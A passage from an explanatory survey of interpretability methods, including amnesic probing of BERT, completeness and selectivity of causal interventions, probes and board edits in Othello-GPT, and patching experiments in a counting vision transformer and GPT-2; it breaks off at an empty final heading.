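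The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it used part-of-speech information than the overall loss is. Accuracy on hidden determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT now predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 afterwards. These errors are what one would expect if BERT had lost information about which class of word belonged in the blank, whereas general damage to the vectors could have made it worse at everything.

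The results above are for the last layer, but Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the later ones run as normal. With the word hidden, removing word classes did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could predict the classes accurately only towards the end of the network. With the word visible, probes predicted the classes with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11. Removing phrase boundaries, which had seemed useless in the last layer, had some effect in the middle layers when the word was hidden. A null result at one layer may only mean that the network has already used the information in earlier layers.

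### Removing too much

In 2025, another team repeated part of the study with more precise tools. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared INLP with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection trains no probes. For each class i it takes the direction

wᵢ = uᵢ − uᵣ

where uᵢ is the average vector of the words in that class and uᵣ is the average vector of all other words. It then projects out these directions once, so it removes 12 directions for twelve classes. LEACE also works in a single step, and its inventors proved that it removes all linear information about the property. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

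| Method | Dependency labels | Parts of speech, 45 classes | Parts of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by the rule Elazar and colleagues had proposed, there was no evidence that BERT used either of them. The original study had found a large gap for the 45 word classes (12.3% against 56.5%), but in the rerun INLP ran for more rounds and removed 765 directions instead of 585. Whether BERT appeared to use these classes therefore depended on how many rounds INLP ran, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference in rounds to chance factors such as the starting weights of the probes.

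The random control also removed more dimensions than INLP did. When the team repeated the test with the word hidden, INLP used 738 directions for dependency labels, but many of them overlapped, so together they reduced the number of independent dimensions in the vectors by only 425. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 738 of them leaves just 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The vectors' average cosine similarity to the originals, which would be 1 if nothing had changed, was 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after random removal. The larger loss probably explains why random removal did more damage, and a fair control would have to remove as many dimensions as INLP does.

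With mean projection and LEACE, random removal had almost no effect, and removing the property always had a larger one. Restoring the correct labels also worked better. For dependency labels, it brought accuracy back to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, compared with 87.1% after INLP. The rerun therefore supports the claim that BERT's last layer uses parts of speech and grammatical roles, but the size of the effect is very different. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of about 87, and removing the 45 word classes now had a larger effect than removing the dependency labels.

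A successful restoration does not prove that the method removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that the removal might also delete other information, and that the output layer could use the supplied label to compensate for the loss. For instance, if INLP had deleted clues to a word's identity, a label identifying the word as a determiner would narrow the choice to a handful.

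### Removing too little

It is also a mistake to infer from an undamaged output that the network did not use the information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on a task where it is known what the answer depends on. Each item pairs a sentence with a copy in which one phrase is replaced by a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. "She bought a rose" implies "She bought a flower", but "She didn't buy a flower" implies "She didn't buy a rose". The answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the rest of the sentence reverses the direction of the implication.

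One of their models, a version of RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT), got 79.8% of the items right. The researchers used INLP to remove the relation between the phrases, and the accuracy of a probe for it fell from 81% to 40%. The model's accuracy on the task did not fall. Removing the other feature made no difference either, and nor did removing both together. They then removed the correct answer itself. Probes for the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model still got 78.2% of the items right. (In a related model, the same removal cost 16.5 points.)

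A model that is right 78% of the time must have access to some information about the answer, so the removal must have been incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues suspected that the vectors carried the same information many times over and that INLP had deleted too few directions to matter, since the features had only two or three classes each. Because the model's final classification layer was linear, they dismissed the possibility that the model used information in a nonlinear form. But a linear layer that could still recover the answer from the erased vectors would be a linear probe that succeeded where the trained ones had failed. Either INLP stopped too soon, or the classifier was not purely linear. The second explanation is quite possible, because RoBERTa's usual classifier has a hidden layer.

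The earlier network with a backup unit is a simple example of the same problem. Its two units, h1 and h2, both equal y, so h = (y, y). If a probe reads only h1, projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and the network still outputs y.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses the same pair of units to show that a large loss can also mislead. If the network reads only h1, erasing h1 destroys the answer, yet a new probe can still recover y from h2. The loss shows that the network was sensitive to one copy of the information, but the experiment didn't test how it would perform with both copies removed. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every removal to check whether the property is gone.

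Rozanova and colleagues tried the reverse operation, which they called mnestic probing. Instead of deleting the directions that INLP finds, they deleted everything else:

h′ = (I − P)h

In the two-unit network, this leaves (y, 0), and the answer is still y. The reverse test therefore shows that h1 can produce the answer, which erasing h1 could not show. In the RoBERTa and BERT models, accuracy rose steeply as the researchers added, one by one, only the directions for the correct answer or for the two features combined. It rose almost as steeply with the directions for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for the feature that reverses the inference, accuracy did not rise much faster than with arbitrary directions, so that feature's role remained uncertain.

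The reverse test also needs careful controls, because restoring more of the vector tends to raise accuracy, whichever directions are restored. Randomly chosen directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes matched the performance of the full vector. A single random comparison could therefore make a useful feature look irrelevant.

Repeated removal solves the two-unit problem. A second probe finds h2, and projecting out its direction leaves (0, 0). Jiang compared single and repeated removal in small networks trained to track a changing state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. On this task and a similar one about reordering, deleting a single probe direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated removal eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting equally many random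 directions eliminated less than 4%. The networks therefore needed information that had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted.

But repeated removal can still leave information behind. After INLP removed 23 directions from one of Jiang's networks, no linear probe could detect the state, yet the network solved the task as well as before. It may have used the information in a nonlinear form, which INLP does not remove. In larger pretrained models, INLP usually reached its limit of 256 directions while probes could still do better than chance.

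Later layers can also rebuild information removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result in the small language model Pythia-70M, where a probe detected passages that the model had memorised. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer greatly weakened the signal there, but part of it returned two layers later. The model still reproduced the passages, and the average probability it gave each word or word piece fell by no more than about 11%.

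### Completeness and selectivity

These failures suggest two requirements for an intervention. It should change the target property thoroughly, and it should leave other properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is a property of an intervention. The selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured is a property of a probe.)

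To measure them, Canby and colleagues train separate "validation" probes on data that the intervention has not used. A validation probe gives a probability for each possible value of a property. The distance δ between two such sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences. After an ideal removal, the probe should find all k values equally likely, so

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(probabilities after removal, equal probabilities)

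For a property that should not change,

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) / m

where m is the largest change that was possible. Suppose a researcher tries to erase whether a subject is singular or plural, and the validation probe still gives singular a probability of 80%. The distance from 50–50 is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities for some other property move from 90–10 to 70–30, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.9 and selectivity is about 0.78. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into one, called reliability, by taking their harmonic mean, which here is about 0.53. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

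They applied these measures to BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the subject's grammatical number, and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank. The table shows the scores in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
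|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | changes its value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes its value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | changes its value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | changes its value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The two removal methods damaged other information the least but fell far short of removing the property. The nonlinear methods, which search for a small change that makes a probe give the opposite answer, changed the target more thoroughly but also disturbed the other noun's number much more. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer models, including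 Llama 3 8B, and reports a method that changes the target completely and is more reliable than the other methods on most tests.

The most revealing comparison is between INLP and AlterRep, because both use the same trained probes. INLP flattens the vector along the probes' directions, while AlterRep pushes it to the other side of the boundary between singular and plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an English noun like "boy" can become "boys" but cannot have no number at all. A vector without number corresponds to no sentence, and the validation probes were not trained on anything like it. INLP's low completeness may therefore be partly a measurement error, since a probe's output for such a vector can be confident but meaningless. Some of the information may also have remained in the vector. The validation probes were nonlinear, and the removal methods scored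 higher on completeness when Canby and colleagues used linear ones instead.

Changing the encoded value affected BERT's output more strongly and consistently than deleting it. Before any intervention, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.6% of the sentences. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep reduced this figure to nearly zero, so BERT made the verb agree with the grammatical number that the researchers had written into the vector.

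## The Othello board: tests by rewriting a decoded state

When Canby and colleagues changed the grammatical number encoded in BERT's vectors, BERT's choice of verbs changed to match. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of test to much richer information, the state of every square on an Othello board. The test is unusually demanding because the rules of the game determine exactly how the model's output should change when one square changes.

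### A model that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of the squares played, with no information about the board, the disc colours or the rules, and the model learned to predict the next square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with a disc on C5, one of four possible first moves, still had an error rate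 of 0.02%.

A disc can change colour many times after a player puts it down, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT and on a copy with random weights to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong. A probe that always answered "empty" would get 47% of them wrong.

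| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | random | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | trained | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| One hidden layer | random | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| One hidden layer | trained | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The random network's activations carry information about the moves, as the trained network's do, but on them a probe with a hidden layer did hardly better than a linear one. The trained network, not the probe, must therefore do most of the computation that derives the board from the moves.

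### Changing one square

To find out whether the model's predictions depend on this board, Li and colleagues rewrote it while the model was running:

1. Give the model an unfinished game and take the activation vector x for the latest move, partway through the layers. Starting at layer 4 worked best.
2. Choose a square, for instance E6, that the probe classifies as white. The target board B′ is the same board with E6 black.
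3. Let L measure how far the probe's output is from B′. Change x in small steps that reduce L, using x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x, until the probe classifies E6 as black. The weights of the probe and the model stay fixed.
4. Run the next layer. It partly restores the old colour, because it also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves. Edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. If B′ allows N legal moves, compare them with the model's N likeliest predictions. Count every illegal move among the predictions and every legal move missing from them.

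The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's unedited predictions. Errors come in pairs because the two sets of moves are the same size, so each illegal move in the predictions means a legal one is missing. An average of 0.12 therefore means the predictions had no errors for at least 94% of the positions.

A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. It could not have learned which moves are legal on these boards by associating the boards with games in its training data.

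Edits like these might work through a normally dormant pathway, but this is less of a concern here than when an edit changes a single behaviour, such as declining to answer, because the pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves for a different board each time.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares of a position one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's preferred move fell. The squares with large effects were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. But a move that traps discs along two lines stays legal if one line is broken, so editing a square in either line has little effect. This resembles the network with a backup unit, except that the redundancy comes from the rules of Othello.

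### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes failed on a quarter to a fifth of the squares, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best linear probe was now right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75.0% for black and white. (Nanda had described the finding earlier in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the result of about 20 hours' work.)

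A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m·t = +1 and white when m·t = −1. Suppose the activations carry m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes

a·m + b·t + c

and needs a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. So no linear probe can succeed, although both m and t are perfectly easy to read. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them.

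The linear probes' error rate fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and picked a colour at random for the rest would be right on about 76% of squares, close to the 75% that linear probes achieved.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the network may encode it in terms the researcher did not think to try. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A model that predicts moves for both players can use the same rules on every turn if it tracks "mine" and "yours", although black and white seem the obvious categories to someone looking at a board.

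Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so their pattern alternates from turn to turn. This is better evidence that the new probe's categories are the model's own than the probe's accuracy, which would not show it by itself. Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

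| Edit | Without editing | Li's method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who owns a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' causal conclusion thus held up, but their account of the format did not. Whether a code counts as linear can also depend on which quantity we say it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

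### Legal moves before the board

If the model always worked out the board and then used it to find legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying the board probes and the model's own output layer to the activations at every layer. From about the thirtieth move, the model often had all the legal moves correct at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the board. This still happened when the probes had to recover only the squares that make those moves legal.

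By that stage most squares are full, and an empty one is likely to be a legal move. The model may be able to rely on simpler clues, such as whether an empty square has the player's discs around it. But editing the decoded board state after move 30 reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

These results are compatible but answer different causal questions. The edits show that the later layers respond to the board representation in endgames, but not that the model's predictions in an unedited endgame depended on it, since the model may already have determined them by another route. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that Othello models use the linear board information causally only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

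### One board or many local rules

A person would find the current position by playing through the moves in order, which takes up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it must do much of the work in parallel. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) think the model combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*).

One rule they found applies when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. It pushes the model's values for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the result. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns, and for three-quarters of them, a single neuron in layers 4 to 6 recognised the pattern almost perfectly. Removing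 one of these neurons usually changed the probability of the corresponding move only slightly, by an average of 1.5% in layers 3 to 6.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more systematically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, with the board state as input. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the model's predictions largely intact, but deleting the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

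Singh and colleagues then deleted only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, this cut the probability of the move to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore act roughly as their trees describe, but in most cases the model could still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms that their method misses.

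The model could still represent the board, because local rules can write their results to a common set of directions that other local rules read. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated tests if a parallel machine ran all its steps at once. The successful edits are hard to explain unless many of the pattern neurons read the same board directions.

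Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide further evidence for a common board. They trained models on two games at once, ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Chawla and colleagues trained separate board probes for each game and found that the directions were only moderately similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.67. But when they used the ordinary game's directions to edit the board in the variant, the predicted moves changed nearly as reliably as with the variant's own directions. Both sets of rules therefore seem to use much the same code for the board. (Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once, and they caution that this may be more than necessary.)

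Models with other architectures also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives reasons to doubt that these models use the board to generalise. In it, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1 and trained Othello models further on a few examples. A model that uses the board to generalise should give the same answer for any two move sequences that reach the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than one with no previous Othello training (0.71). It scored lower than the untrained one on giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84).

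The models tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the board itself, they often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. Their test changes the model's weights, so it mainly measures what the model learns easily and is weaker evidence of what it used beforehand. But the result suggests a limit to the earlier experiments. A probe can recover the colour of a disc surrounded by full lines even when that disc affects no legal move and the model therefore doesn't need its colour on that turn.

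How far a model relies on the board also depends on its training data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe an earlier study of a model trained on championship games. The model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Li and colleagues' own championship model made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and even their best probes on it got 9.4% of squares wrong. In the model trained on random games, Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. They did not test whether changing the activations would produce each kind of violation, and left that to future work.

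Othello-GPT most plausibly has a shared board state, which local rules build and use, along with shortcuts that sometimes make the full board unnecessary. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a similar pattern, "fractured understanding", in which a network's competence is real but spread over many fragments that each work locally.

### What counts as representing the board

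Researchers who agree about all these experiments can still disagree about whether the model represents the board. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. She divides a system into an upstream part, which produces an activation vector for each input, and a downstream part, which turns the vector into an output. The pattern of activations over all the inputs in a task represents a property if:

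1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. For example, BERT might wrongly judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. For Harding, a vector misrepresents an input if it leads the downstream part to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Li and colleagues' edits deliberately cause such misrepresentation: the edited vector encodes a board that the moves did not produce, and the later layers predict moves for that board. The faulty rule about A4 may cause it naturally whenever later layers fail to correct the mistake.

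Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, and other philosophers accept only some of them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) still requires that the model use the information, but treats the third criterion, misrepresentation, as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the third criterion, and objects that a general account should not make representation relative to a task. Informational theories require less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT to explain that, on the simplest of these theories, a successful probe is already good evidence that a model represents something, because to represent something is to carry information about it.

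Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, turn a view of this kind into a formal definition. Let h be a pattern of activity and π a procedure for reading a signal out of it. Then

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

The definition ignores what caused h because Onoo and colleagues want to account for illusions and dreams, in which brain activity has a content that nothing in front of the person explains. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, their brain activity represents a snake, and it misrepresents the scene because the readout differs from the truth. To exclude trivial cases, the readout procedure must give the right answer for at least two inputs with different true signals. The definition also allows many patterns to represent the same thing. Onoo and colleagues could accurately reconstruct a picture from the lower and middle layers of the image classifier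 VGG19 even after adding a lot of noise to the activations.

In a hypothetical version of Othello-GPT, probes recover every square, but editing the decoded board never changes the predicted moves because the model computes them in some other way. On Harding's criteria, the activations carry information about the board but do not represent it for the task of predicting moves. They might represent it for another task, such as counting discs, if the system used the information there. Information about a single square, however, can count as used even if it makes no difference on some turns, because Harding's criteria apply to a whole pattern of activations across a task.

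On the readout account, the imaginary model represents the board simply because the probe recovers it. Even the network with random weights would represent some squares, since the nonlinear probe classified about 74% of them correctly. By comparison, Nanda and colleagues scored only 61.8% by always choosing the most likely state for each square at that point in the game. The account would also imply that the random network misrepresents the remaining squares, although it has learned nothing about Othello.

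This is a strange result if representation is supposed to explain what a model does, but the readout account doesn't specify what π should be. In the rope example, the readout is the person's own report, which depends on how the rest of the brain uses the activity. In one of the dream examples, it is a decoder that researchers trained. If π is the later part of Othello-GPT, the readout account comes much closer to Harding's, because the imaginary model's later layers would not recover the board. If π is a probe, saying that the model represents the board means only that the board is decodable.

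## Object counts and names: tests by transplanting activations

The edits to Othello-GPT installed values that a probe specified. Activation patching instead copies values from another run of the same model, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand how the model encodes something. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang both patched an object-counting network and trained probes on its activations to compare the results layer by layer.

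### Six transplants in a counting network

Huang and Chang used a twelve-layer vision transformer already trained on photographs. It cuts a picture into square patches and keeps one vector for each patch, as a language model does for each token. It also keeps a vector for a summary token, usually called CLS, and computes its answer from that vector after the last layer. They trained the network further on artificial pictures of one to ten black shapes, each either a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. It learned to count the shapes without error, including in pictures held back for testing.

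The main experiments used a picture of a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and a copy of that picture without B. The network answers 2 for the first picture and 1 for the second. The table shows the results of copying vectors between the network's runs on the two pictures.

| Vectors copied | From the picture with | Into the picture with | Change in the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
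| B | two shapes | one shape | 1 to 2 | early |
| empty patches in B's place | one shape | two shapes | 2 to 1 | early |
| A | two shapes | one shape | 1 to 2 | middle |
| A | one shape | two shapes | 2 to 1 | middle |
| summary token | two shapes | one shape | 1 to 2 | final |
| summary token | one shape | two shapes | 2 to 1 | final |

The results for A are surprising because A is in the same place in both pictures, so copying its vector neither adds nor removes a shape. By the middle layers, the vector must contain some information about the rest of the picture.

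Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from a single vector. All the probes did badly in the early layers. In the middle layers, where A's vector could change the answer, probes on object patches were improving but still inaccurate. Their accuracy exceeded 90% only in the final layers, where transplanting the same vectors no longer had any effect. The summary token's probe exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before transplanting that token could change the answer.

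Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still carrying information from the object patches to the summary token. Changing an object patch therefore changes the answer, while changing the summary token has little effect because later layers keep adding information from the unchanged patches. On this account, the transfer is over by the final layers, so only the summary token affects the answer.

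Part of this follows from the network's design. Information in an object patch after the last layer cannot affect the answer, however accurately a probe reads it. It is harder to interpret why transplanting the summary token in the middle layers failed to change the answer. Later layers might use the count stored there but also correct it after a transplant, much as Othello-GPT partly restored the old colour of an edited square. Transplanting the summary token while preventing later layers from updating it could test this.

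The claim that middle-layer object patches carry little information about the count is also uncertain. The probe had to choose among ten counts after training on 750 pictures, whereas a transplant only had to change which of two neighbouring counts the model favoured. A rough signal for "more" or "fewer" might be enough for the transplant to work.

Tests with more shapes fit this reading. Copying the rectangle's vectors from a picture of three shapes into a picture of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (layer numbers in this section count from zero), but never to 3. With four shapes, copying the vectors for the rectangle and one square briefly raised the answer from 1 to 3, but no combination tried raised it to 4. The patches moved the answer towards the other picture's count without reliably reproducing it. The evidence comes from one trained network, two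 kinds of shape and 20 pairs of pictures, so it shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

### Probes and causal effects in Chameleon-7B

Much larger models show similar mismatches. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. Instead of patching activations, they deleted the direction that separates text tokens from image tokens in Chameleon-7B while the model worked on text-only tasks. Deleting it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on following walking directions and raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. Deleting it at layer 20 hardly affected the walking task.

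A probe on the full vectors distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, so its accuracy did not show that layer 5 was special. High accuracy was almost guaranteed, because one task is full of words like "left" and "forward" and the other of words like "True" and "False". A probe restricted to the deleted direction was also 100% accurate at layer 5, but it averaged 98% over layers 7 to 15, so it would not have singled out layer 5 either.

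In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction whose removal did the most specific damage distinguished the tasks with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, but removing any one of 100 random directions had less effect. Choosing the most decodable direction would therefore have missed the one whose removal did the most specific damage.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that the model Emu3 represents where a walk ends but fails to use that information. A probe could tell with 90.4% accuracy whether a walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer, while Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the walking questions correctly. But the probe did best at the first layer, so it may have relied on simple cues in the wording rather than on a position the model had worked out. And since the questions have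 yes-or-no answers, a score so far below half suggests that Emu3 often failed to answer in the expected form.

### Patching along one direction in GPT-2

Huang and Chang transplanted whole vectors. Researchers often want to know which part of a vector carries some information, but patching only a part can mislead in a way that patching the whole does not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with GPT-2 Small, which can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary".

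Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the last token's residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. Heads in later layers use the signal to ignore that name and copy the other one. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed very little.

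Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction carrying the signal, both in the hidden activations of that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the answer. For a direction v of length one, the patch is

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

This gives h the source's value along v and leaves h unchanged in every direction perpendicular to v. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where preference is the difference between the scores (logits) of the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

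| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, minus the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, minus the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
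| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The MLP results look paradoxical. Patching one direction nearly halved the preference, but patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it.

### How two idle units can flip an output

A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. For an input x, let h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and let the output be h3 + 2·h2, which always equals x. No weight connects h1 to the output. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is 0 for every input. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

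Suppose we run the network on x = −1 and patch in the activation along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = +1. The direction v mixes the two idle units equally. The value along v is 1/√2 in the source run and −1/√2 in the original run, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0).

| Patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h1 and h2 in full | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
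| h3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Patching along v flips the output just as patching h3 does. The size of the patch depends on how h1 varies with the input, and half of that change goes into h2, which affects the output. But h2 never equals 1 on a real input. Copying h1 and h2 in full leaves h2 at 0 and has no effect. A researcher who tested only the direction v would wrongly conclude that the network uses the information in h1.

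The MLP in GPT-2 can have many directions like this. Its output weights turn 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found that the part of their MLP direction that doesn't affect the output distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the rest did. The name order could therefore be decoded from the MLP's activations, though little of that information normally reached its output.

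They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and its effect was even stronger. This is good evidence that the search can succeed without a mechanism learned in training. The residual-stream direction held up much better, since its effect hardly changed when they removed the part of it that the name-copying heads ignore. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream. Everything the earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

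The same problem helps explain why, as Hase and colleagues had found, editing a fact can work in a layer that shows little sign of storing it. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used interventions along a single direction to approximate edits made with the ROME method. These interventions often worked about as well as the edits, but they had almost no effect without the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. An edit can succeed by activating a pathway that the model did not previously use for the fact.

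### Illusion or discovery

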